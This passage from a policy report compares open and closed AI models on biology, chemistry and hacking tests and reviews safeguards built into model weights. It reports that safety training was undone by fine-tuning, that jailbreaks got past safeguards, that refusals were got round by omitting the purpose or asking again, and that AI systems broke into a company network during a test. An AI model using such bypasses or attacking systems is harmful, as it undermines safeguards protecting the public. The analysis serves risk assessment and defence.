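Evidence on chemical weapons is much weaker. Reflection AI used one chemistry test, a public set of 408 multiple-choice questions on which random guessing would average 25 per cent. The 13 open models scored between 58.6 and 78.2 per cent, with GLM-5.3 highest and Beam at 62.4 per cent. The company gives no score for human chemists, so it is hard to say whether 78 per cent is alarming.

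The test has other weaknesses. It leaves out the most sensitive knowledge and does not measure whether a model can write a plan or help with a failed reaction. Reflection AI took each model's most probable answer without letting the model reason first, which may have understated what reasoning models can do. Public questions can also end up in training data and inflate scores. Wallace and colleagues deliberately trained the attacker's version of gpt-oss on this question set, among others.

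OpenAI's release decision has the same gap. Its safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in "Biological and Chemical" risk, but the tests that Wallace and colleagues describe are about biology. The trials with human participants described above were also about biology. BioTIER includes some questions on toxins, but it measures whether a model will answer, not whether the answer is correct.

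Government testing has not clearly filled the gap. According to NIST, CAISI tested the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking on cyber, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. NIST describes a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro that includes chemistry and biology, but the test measures general scientific reasoning. CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI concentrated on cyber capabilities. A government that considers chemical weapons a leading danger of AI should at least publish a comparison of models with working chemists, and a study of whether models help people who already have some training.

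### Open biological design models

Biological design models are a different kind of system. They learn from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and suggest new sequences with properties the user wants. Researchers use them to look for medicines and enzymes, but Marshall and colleagues note that they have also raised concern about AI-designed pathogens. A beginner would struggle to use a design model, so the immediate worry is a skilled user, or a beginner guided by a general model that can operate the design tool.

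Rules written for general-purpose models, including the EU's systemic-risk duties, mostly don't cover specialised models. The US definition of a dual-use foundation model covers only models that work in a wide range of contexts. China's draft export controls mention specialised abilities, but in an entry on large models.

Regulators could address some of the risk indirectly by testing general models with design tools attached. Marshall and colleagues describe an existing benchmark, ABLE, that measures how well language models use such tools. DNA synthesis screening still applies, although a truly new sequence is harder to recognise than a copy of a known one.

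### What the evidence supports in each bloc

The evidence gives the United States no good reason to ban today's open models over biology. The best trial found at most modest help for beginners, and similar models are already public. But the evidence does not justify leaving biology out of the federal review, because the tests conflict. Models score at expert level on written tests, but laboratory results are weak. In its draft, the AI Safety Institute tells developers to err on the side of caution in that situation. Developers should test a version trained for misuse and publish the result against a fixed level as well as against other open models. There is an even stronger case for making DNA screening compulsory for all buyers, not only those with federal funding, because screening would work against misuse of models that nobody can withdraw.

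The EU's Code of Practice already asks for most of this from models in the systemic-risk category. Whether it covers the right models is another matter. Reflection AI trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens with 23.4 billion active parameters, so by the six-operations rule, its first stage of training took:

6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is a third of the EU threshold, although the model had the highest score on the human pathogens test. Reflection AI then spent four weeks on further training with about 10,500 Nvidia chips. If each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, running them at about a tenth of full speed would have been enough to reach the threshold. Beam's legal status may therefore depend on how the Commission counts the further training, which has little to do with how much the model knows about pathogens. This is another reason for the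 Commission to designate models on the basis of tests.

The evidence supports China's decision to name weapons knowledge as a danger, but not its reliance on recommendations. Chinese models came first in three of the four biology tests and in the chemistry test, and no Chinese model in Reflection AI's comparison refused more than 35.9 per cent of dangerous biology questions. Chinese models also make up much of the baseline that American and European developers use to measure their own releases. This strengthens the case for asking about test results when a company registers a large open model.

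## What open models add to cyber misuse and how far they trail closed ones

A model can do much of the work of a cyberattack itself, whereas a biological attacker still has to carry out a model's suggestions in a laboratory. Evaluators can therefore test a model's cyber abilities by giving it a network to break into. The American federal review exempts open models, and the best defence of this exemption is that they trail closed ones. That defence depends on how much later comparable open models are released and on what defenders can do in the meantime.

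### Seventy tasks and a simulated company

The most detailed public measurement of the lag is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as web exploitation, reverse engineering and cryptography. Eighteen of the tasks need a technical background but little security experience, and eight would normally require someone with more than ten years in the field.

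Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models from February. However, eight tasks are not many for judging expert ability. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The 32-step attack starts after the intruder has gained initial access and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was released. The headline lag of 4 to 7 months therefore applies to the best open model, and the runner-up was further behind on long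 attacks.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few network simulations, and because a model may stall from poor planning even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. An attacker might get past a planning failure by doing a step manually or by using better software to direct the model.

In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap has narrowed. AISI warns that its newer result does not show whether open models will repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. It tested only cyber capabilities and says the result supports no conclusions about others, so it is not evidence of a short lag in virology.

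Open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run. In the U.S. AI Safety Institute's formula for cyber risk, harm grows with the number of attempts, but extra attempts help only with tasks the model can sometimes complete.

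### A lag in hacking and a lag in everything

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model, had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. The four-month figure is an average over all the leading open models since January.

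Epoch AI's four-month lag and AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months measure different things. AISI compares two open models with closed models on hacking tasks alone, while Epoch AI's general index also reflects abilities such as mathematics and ordinary programming. Epoch AI's separate cyber index allows a fairer comparison. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, matched the scores closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. On Epoch AI's measures, open models are therefore further behind in hacking than in general ability.

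The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers one explanation for the gap. If Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, as US officials allege, they will collect few examples of advanced hacking because the American services block such requests. This explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is correct, safeguards on closed models also slow open models' progress in hacking, at least until an open developer trains for it directly.

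### CAISI's scores and who else has checked them

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025 on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench. That November, it reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives results on two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and CTF-Archive. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult hacking puzzles.

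| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | No score | About 32%, estimated from part of the test |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI turned off the American services' outer safeguards for these tests, so an ordinary GPT-5.5 customer would get less help than its score suggests.

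CAISI also sent 30 openly malicious requests to GLM-5.2. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. An attacker therefore doesn't need a jailbreak if they leave out their purpose. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past these refusals by asking again.

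CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American models to beat Chinese ones. That could lead it to understate what Chinese models can do or to exaggerate their danger. Some of its methods guard against this. It ran the published weights on its own servers and checked its set-up for errors by reproducing two of Z.ai's benchmark results. It judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, and AISI found the same on its short tasks.

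Private companies have also tested GLM-5.2. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security firm Semgrep on flaws that let one user open another's records. GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent, two set-ups built on Claude Code scored 37 and 28 per cent, and Semgrep's purpose-built system scored 53 to 61 per cent. In a hacking contest run by Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, more than any other open model, while Claude Opus with Graphistry's tools solved 35. These results broadly agree with the government ones and show that the software around a model can matter as much as a few months of progress in the model itself.

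### How close GLM-5.3 came

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Outside tests support the warning, which on its own might have been an exaggeration to attract attention.

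Anthropic published tests of GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If the attempts were independent, chance would produce a difference at least this large about half the time. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed every time. Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards in place.

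Checks by others are useful because Anthropic has a commercial interest. Irregular, a security research firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a different test. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

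Irregular also found that memorised code can inflate scores on tests of this kind. It asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source software, and in about 80 per cent of the successful runs that it examined, the model had drawn on code memorised in training. A model that has memorised the original code can spot the change without being very good at finding flaws. Closed models do this too, so the higher scores do not necessarily change how far open models trail them. Memorisation should also matter less on ExploitBench, where the model already has the patch and only has to build the attack.

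| Estimate | Open model | What the testers measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Several hacking benchmarks combined | About 4 months, from release dates |
| NIST, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Hacking ability | About 4 months |
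| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading open models | General ability | 4 months on average |

One estimate puts GLM-5.3 four months behind, level with the closed models of April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The other puts it 6 to 7 months behind, before that jump in capability. GLM-5.3 has probably caught up with Mythos Preview at turning a known flaw into an attack, but perhaps not at hacking overall. The shorter figure is safer for planning defences, because preparing two months too early does far less harm than preparing two months too late.

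### From a lag to a date

The lag can also serve as a rough forecast. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Adding AISI's lag to that date gives a window in which an open model might do the same:

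7 April + 4 months = 7 August 2026

7 April + 7 months = 7 November 2026

This is an extrapolation from only two open models, and AISI itself did not claim that its lag would hold after April's jump.

Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 reached this point slightly early, completing the attack in one of ten attempts in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, less than four months after the Mythos Preview announcement, and TechInformed confirms that it later did.

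Kimi K3 was further behind when measured by its average of 17 steps, about the same as the 16 that Opus 4.6, a model five months older, had averaged in AISI's April test. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps by the time of the joint test, and the two most reliable completed the attack in six and seven of their ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure reliability well, since one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

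A first success still matters, because an attacker with a private copy can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

A real network would be harder to attack than the simulation, which has no active defenders, because failed attempts can alert the network's owners. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone directs it and gives it initial access. Many small organisations probably have such systems. AISI has listed no network test of an open-weight model since, so the public does not know whether GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro would succeed more often than Kimi K3.

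### What defenders can fix in time

The lag helps only if defenders finish their work before it ends. The time they have to spare is:

lag − time to find the flaw − time to write the fix − time for users to install it

Suppose a defender gets a new closed model on its first day, finds a flaw with it in 30 days and writes a fix in another 30, and users take 60 days to install the update. With a lag of five months, or 150 days, the users are safe with 30 days to spare, and with a lag of four months they have none. For a hospital device whose owner updates it once a year, neither lag is nearly long enough. The federal review could add up to 30 days at the start, when agencies have a closed model before other trusted partners do.

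Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser shows how fast a well-staffed defender can fix vulnerabilities. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity. Anthropic says Mozilla delivered fixes to hundreds of millions of users in Firefox 148. With early access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla then fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

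Few software makers have a security team like Mozilla's or an update system that reaches as many users. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Someone still has to write a fix for each one, and someone else has to install it.

Fixing a flaw also creates a risk, because the patch reveals where the flaw was. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a fix, to protect people who update slowly. That precaution now protects them much less, because a model can build attacks from the patch itself. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built 8 working attacks from 18 recent Firefox patches and 8 complete attacks from 21 patches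 to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public.

According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open model GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into attacks that need a single click from the victim. The fixes were public in the source code but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

So the release lag gives defenders a head start only on flaws that a closed model can find first. Once an open model has caught up, every new patch starts a race between attackers studying it and users installing it. Software makers can shorten that race by releasing each fix to users as soon as they publish its code. Owners of systems that can't be updated quickly need other protection, such as disconnecting them from the internet. Governments that promote open models should help pay for this, since hospitals and small utilities are unlikely to manage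 it alone.

### Defence in public, misuse in private

There is much less public evidence that criminals have used open-weight models in real attacks than there is of what the models can do. In the best-known AI intrusion of 2026, OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face during a test, with no criminal directing them.

Defensive use is easier to document. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 against that intrusion, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Cisco has released Antares, a set of open-weight models that look for vulnerabilities in code. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 together with OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's two-week restriction on GLM-5.3 with OpenAI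 and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the most capable hacking models.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same Next Web article, considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both points are fair but apply to different organisations. Hugging Face has engineers who can set up a model during an attack. A hospital usually depends on a supplier, so it gains from open models only if the supplier uses them well.

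The lack of documented misuse is only weakly reassuring, because misuse of an open model is hard to detect. When someone attacks with a hosted model, its provider may have the account details, payment record, prompts and time of each request, which investigators can compare with activity on the victim's network. If the attacker ran a private copy, investigators have only what was left on the victim's systems, such as malicious code and network addresses. They may be unable to tell from these whether a model was involved, let alone which one, and fine-tuning can make a model's output harder to recognise.

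This also distorts any count of known cases. Suppose 100 criminals use closed models and 100 use open ones. Providers catch 30 of the first group through their logs, while investigators identify the model used by only 2 of the second. The public record would show 15 times as much misuse of closed models, although equal numbers of criminals used each kind.

Misuse of an open model can still leave some records. A company that hosts the model for customers can keep logs, a firm that rents out computing power knows who paid for it, and police may find the model on a computer they seize. The first two help little if the attacker owns the hardware, and the third requires police to have found the attacker already. The absence of known cases was more reassuring when Kapoor and colleagues cited it in 2024, because open models were then weak at finding vulnerabilities. An open model has since completed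 a simulated network attack, so governments should give more weight to test results than to the small number of known cases.

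## Whether safeguards can be built into the weights

An attacker who has a model's weights can undo ordinary refusal training, as OpenAI showed with gpt-oss. Researchers have therefore tried to make models unable to help with dangerous tasks, or at least hard to retrain for them. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, remove that knowledge from a finished model, or harden the model against later fine-tuning. Filtering the data has worked best so far, but the good results come from small models and concern biology and medicine, not hacking.

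### Leaving the material out

A language model acquires most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it processes a huge collection of text. If that text contains almost nothing on a dangerous subject, an attacker can extract little about it from the model.

The most thorough public test is by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, Britain's AISI and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in how the team had filtered their data:

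1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats.
2. A program searched every training document for these terms. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents contained too few to matter and stayed in.
3. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and judged which were really about the unwanted subject.
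4. The team removed those documents and trained the model on the rest.

In a stricter version, the team skipped the classifier and removed everything the search had flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. They first had to clean up the test, because a model could have scored 46 per cent by always picking the longest answer. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. They found no loss of ability outside biology.

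The models also withstood extensive fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, in 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). That was more than ten times what the comparison safeguards could resist. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, which resembles what an ordinary business might do, did not restore the knowledge either.

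However, a filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. A model with a search tool could find such text by itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search can find the information, the user could have found it without the model. That is fair for a single fact, but less so for a long project in which the user has to know what to look for. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that human experts search their own field better than beginners do, and that nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of large models.

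### What filtering costs legitimate users

Filters remove harmless text too. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, report that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier could catch 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but that only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Suppose a collection of a million documents contains 10,000 hazardous ones. The classifier would catch 9,800 of them and miss 200. In total it would flag:

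9,800 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 22,300 documents

About 12,500 harmless documents would therefore also be removed. Most would presumably be about ordinary biology, so biologists would lose the most.

More precise filtering reduces this drawback. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show any dangerous ability, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. The largest filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored at about the level of guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other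 subjects.

Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made it easier to train a model to refuse questions about the filtered subject, despite the worry that a model that has never met a subject will not recognise such questions. After the same refusal training, their best token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it still answered ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The filtering method therefore affects how useful a model is as well as how much it knows.

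### Making a finished model forget

Filtering requires a developer to decide what to exclude before an expensive training run, while unlearning can be done on a model that has already been trained. In a typical method, the developer collects text on the subject the model should forget and text on subjects it should retain. The developer then trains the model further so that its internal response to the unwanted text turns into noise while its response to the other text stays the same.

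Unlearning and safety training mostly block access to knowledge without deleting it, so the knowledge comes back easily. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can undo the leading methods within dozens of fine-tuning steps. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiment, restoring the knowledge took 13 times as much text after their strictest filtering as after unlearning.

Unlearning does have an advantage when the prompt supplies the missing text. Circuit breaking, a related technique that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, stopped the *Deep Ignorance* models from answering even with the abstract in the prompt. Filtering and circuit breaking together gave better protection than either alone. But no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the missing text.

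Shilov and colleagues tested a method between filtering and unlearning. During training, text labelled as biology changes only a small reserved part of the model. When training ends, the developer sets that part to zero, which removes most of the model's biology knowledge. The main benefit is that labelling mistakes matter less, because what the model learns from unlabelled biology text also tends to be stored in the reserved part. The team used a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia and measured how much biology text it took to restore the lost knowledge.

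| Method | Text needed to restore the knowledge |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering biology and neighbouring subjects | 92 million tokens |
| Reserving part of the model, then deleting it | 92 million tokens |

The reserved-part method was thus about as durable as filtering. It made training on everything else about 6 per cent slower, and users also lost the model's knowledge of harmless biology.

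### Hardening a model against fine-tuning

In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model on harmful material, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The developer repeats this many times, mixing in ordinary training to preserve the model's general ability.

TAR, a method of this kind, attracted attention in 2024 with encouraging reported results, but it did poorly in later tests. O'Brien and colleagues did not use TAR as a comparison in 2025 because it was resource-intensive and delicate. They cite earlier studies in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly and left models less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks.

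In *TamperBench*, the broadest test since then, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways. Five were versions of one Llama model to which other researchers had added special defences, including TAR. The team scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on how fully it complied and how specific and convincing it was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general test, because a model that complies but has become incompetent is of little use.

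Each of the 21 models had at least one weakness that raised its score above 0.74. The special defences made some attacks harder, but an attacker needs only one that works. Hossain and colleagues tested whether models keep refusing, so their result is not evidence against filtering, which leaves the model without the knowledge whether or not it refuses.

Developers of defences have also tended to overrate them. According to Casper and colleagues, research teams often report that their own method withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but when other researchers attack, the most any method has withstood is several hundred steps. One reason is that developers usually train against a narrow set of attacks, and attackers can choose others. The *Deep Ignorance* result also comes from the team that built the filter, though the team has published its models so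 that others can check. It concedes that a different attack would probably recover more than its own did.

### The price of an attack

Ten thousand steps sounds like a lot, but the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. At a hypothetical rental price of $4 an hour for each, that is:

17 × 2 × $4 = $136

An attacker with the resources for this probably has enough for ten times as much. Casper and colleagues therefore doubt that the resistance built into any model so far is a real barrier to misuse.

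The text needed for fine-tuning may be harder to get than the computing power. O'Brien and colleagues used biology documents from a research collection that, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. Those documents were a harmless substitute, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. This could stop a lone amateur, but it would not stop a state laboratory or an attacker with the budget of millions that OpenAI assumed when it tested gpt-oss. There is no good evidence on how much dangerous text an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be. Filtering is best understood as a way to reduce the number of people who can misuse a model, and it is still worth doing when it adds less than 1 per cent to the cost of training.

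### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge that appears in only a small share of documents, such as how a particular virus behaves. A model is unlikely to work this out from unrelated documents. Filtering has been much less successful against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text or trying to comply with harmful requests, because a model can learn these almost anywhere in its training data.

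Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering out a whole field of science gives lasting protection, but filtering out a niche topic within a field does not. Wider filters, however, damage more legitimate research. Biology is still a favourable case for filtering, because most users of a general model never need advanced virology, and a developer could offer the unfiltered version to vetted laboratories on a hosted service.

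Hacking is mostly a skill, and it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, since both depend on understanding how code works and where it goes wrong. A developer could filter collections of malware and step-by-step accounts of past attacks from the training data. That would leave fewer ready-made attacks for the model to repeat, but a model that reads code well could probably still find new flaws. Filtering widely enough to prevent this would make the model poor at programming, one of the main uses of these models. Casper and colleagues list the problem as an open question, naming offensive and defensive security as skills that are hard to separate.

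The known weakness of filtering is also a bigger problem when the aim is to prevent cyberattacks. A filtered biology model fails unless someone gives it the missing text, but a cyberattacker normally gives the model access to the target, such as a program, a network or a newly published patch. The model then already has most of the specific information and needs general skill from its training.

Unlearning has not solved this either. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) says that existing methods damage a model's usefulness. The method it proposes is meant to make programming models forget particular code, such as code whose owners object to its use, while preserving their ability to write code. This makes it unsuitable against hacking, because the ability to hack depends on general coding skill.

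### No proper test at frontier scale

No public experiment has shown whether filtering would work on a frontier model. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training one of the *Deep Ignorance* models took:

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP

That is about 1/440 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The team stopped training once the models could answer half the questions in the standard biology test, so the models were not competitive even with others of their size.

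Filtering may work better or worse in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as they added computing power. But larger models also learn more from each example, so the few hazardous documents that a filter misses may be enough to teach them. They may also be able to infer dangerous facts from harmless ones, and they are certainly better at using documents found through search. Rathi and Radford's measurements stop at 1.8 billion parameters, so the trend is not a reliable guide to a model several hundred times larger.

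OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is the closest thing to a large test, and the result is discouraging. Wallace and colleagues say that OpenAI reused the weapons filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. After the same training to stop refusals, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict.

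This was not a controlled experiment, since the two models differed in other ways, and halving a dataset is far milder than removing it. OpenAI has not published the details of its filters. Wallace and colleagues also see a possible benefit, because if cutting the data made little difference, an attacker may gain little by putting it back. But that doesn't help if the model already contains too much hazardous knowledge. The result shows that a developer cannot assume its filter worked and has to measure how much of that knowledge remains.

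Few developers have published such measurements. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation available in October 2025 for one popular 2025 language model from each of ten developers. Six developers described some selection of training data for safety, often in a few sentences, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Only OpenAI reported testing a maliciously fine-tuned version of its model, although Thinking Machines has since done something similar for its Inkling models. Developers may have done work they haven't published.

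Reflection AI's Beam, from November 2026, shows how little has changed. The company filtered its training data for personal information and sexual content, and says it will add filters aimed at individual harms in future. A biology filter would have been a precaution that took little effort. For safety, the company relied mainly on a separately trained "teacher" model, whose behaviour it merged into Beam. This affects which questions Beam answers but does not remove knowledge from its weights, and Beam came first among open models on the human pathogens test.

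### What each set of rules assumes

American, European and Chinese documents all mention safeguards of this kind, but they differ in how much proof they expect.

| Document | What it expects of safeguards in the weights | Could a developer meet it for biology? | For hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US draft guidelines | Evidence that the safeguard works before anyone relies on it | Possibly, by filtering and then testing the result | No safeguard has the evidence |
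| EU Code of Practice | Robustness under attack, including fine-tuning | Not shown for any large model | No |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Sensitive data left out of training | Yes, by filtering | It asks for assessment, not a durable safeguard |

The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists filtering, unlearning and tamper-resistant training as possible measures. It warns that the effectiveness of such measures varies widely, calls safeguards "often brittle", and notes that some of them reduce transparency or researchers' access. This account predates *Deep Ignorance* but is still accurate. A developer could follow the institute's guidelines for biology if it filtered its data, fine-tuned the model as an attacker would, and found the remaining risk tolerable. If the model were good at hacking, a developer following the same guidelines would look to safeguards outside the weights or delay release.

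The EU's Code is the most demanding. Refusal training, unlearning and the hardening methods tested so far would all fail its robustness requirement if the model were dangerous without them. Data filtering might meet the requirement for biology, but the Code applies to models presumed to use hundreds of times more training compute than those in *Deep Ignorance*. A signatory would have to repeat the experiment on its own model, with a search tool attached and a more realistic attacker's budget than the $136 used there.

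For now, it is safer for developers to show that their model doesn't need such a safeguard. OpenAI argued this for gpt-oss in biology, and its model card reports that the version trained for hacking also stayed below the company's High level. As open models improve at hacking, fewer developers will be able to show this, and no known change to the weights would let them publish a dangerous hacking model and still satisfy a strict reading of the Code.

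China's framework is the easiest to satisfy because it recommends excluding sensitive data but does not call for checking whether the model has learned the material anyway. But the filtering in the *Deep Ignorance* models failed in the situation the framework's drafters warn about, in which extremists connect a model to a collection of documents. The drafters could improve the framework without banning anything by asking developers to test a filtered model with the relevant documents supplied and report what it can do.

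## Who answers for a model after release, at home and across borders

No safeguard built into a large model's weights is known to survive a determined attacker, so it matters whom authorities can hold responsible once the weights are public. Several people and companies often handle a released model. For example, the developer uploads it to a hosting site, someone downloads and modifies it, a company builds a service on the modified version, and a private user runs another copy at home.

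| Who has the model | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | State disclosure laws and voluntary federal commitments | AI Act duties, heaviest for systemic-risk models | Registration of listed exports; filing for its own public service |
| Hosting site | Voluntary advice | General duties to handle reports of illegal content | General internet rules |
| Modifier | Voluntary advice | Becomes a provider only after a very large change | Filing only if it offers a public service |
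| Company with a public service | Voluntary advice and ordinary law | AI Act duties for its product | Responsible for content; often has to file |
| Private user | Criminal law | Criminal law | Criminal law |

The US, the EU and China can all enforce rules against an identifiable company with an office, but they have no good way to do so against a person who quietly retrains a model to remove its refusals, unless that person commits a crime and leaves traceable evidence.

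### The EU's one-third rule

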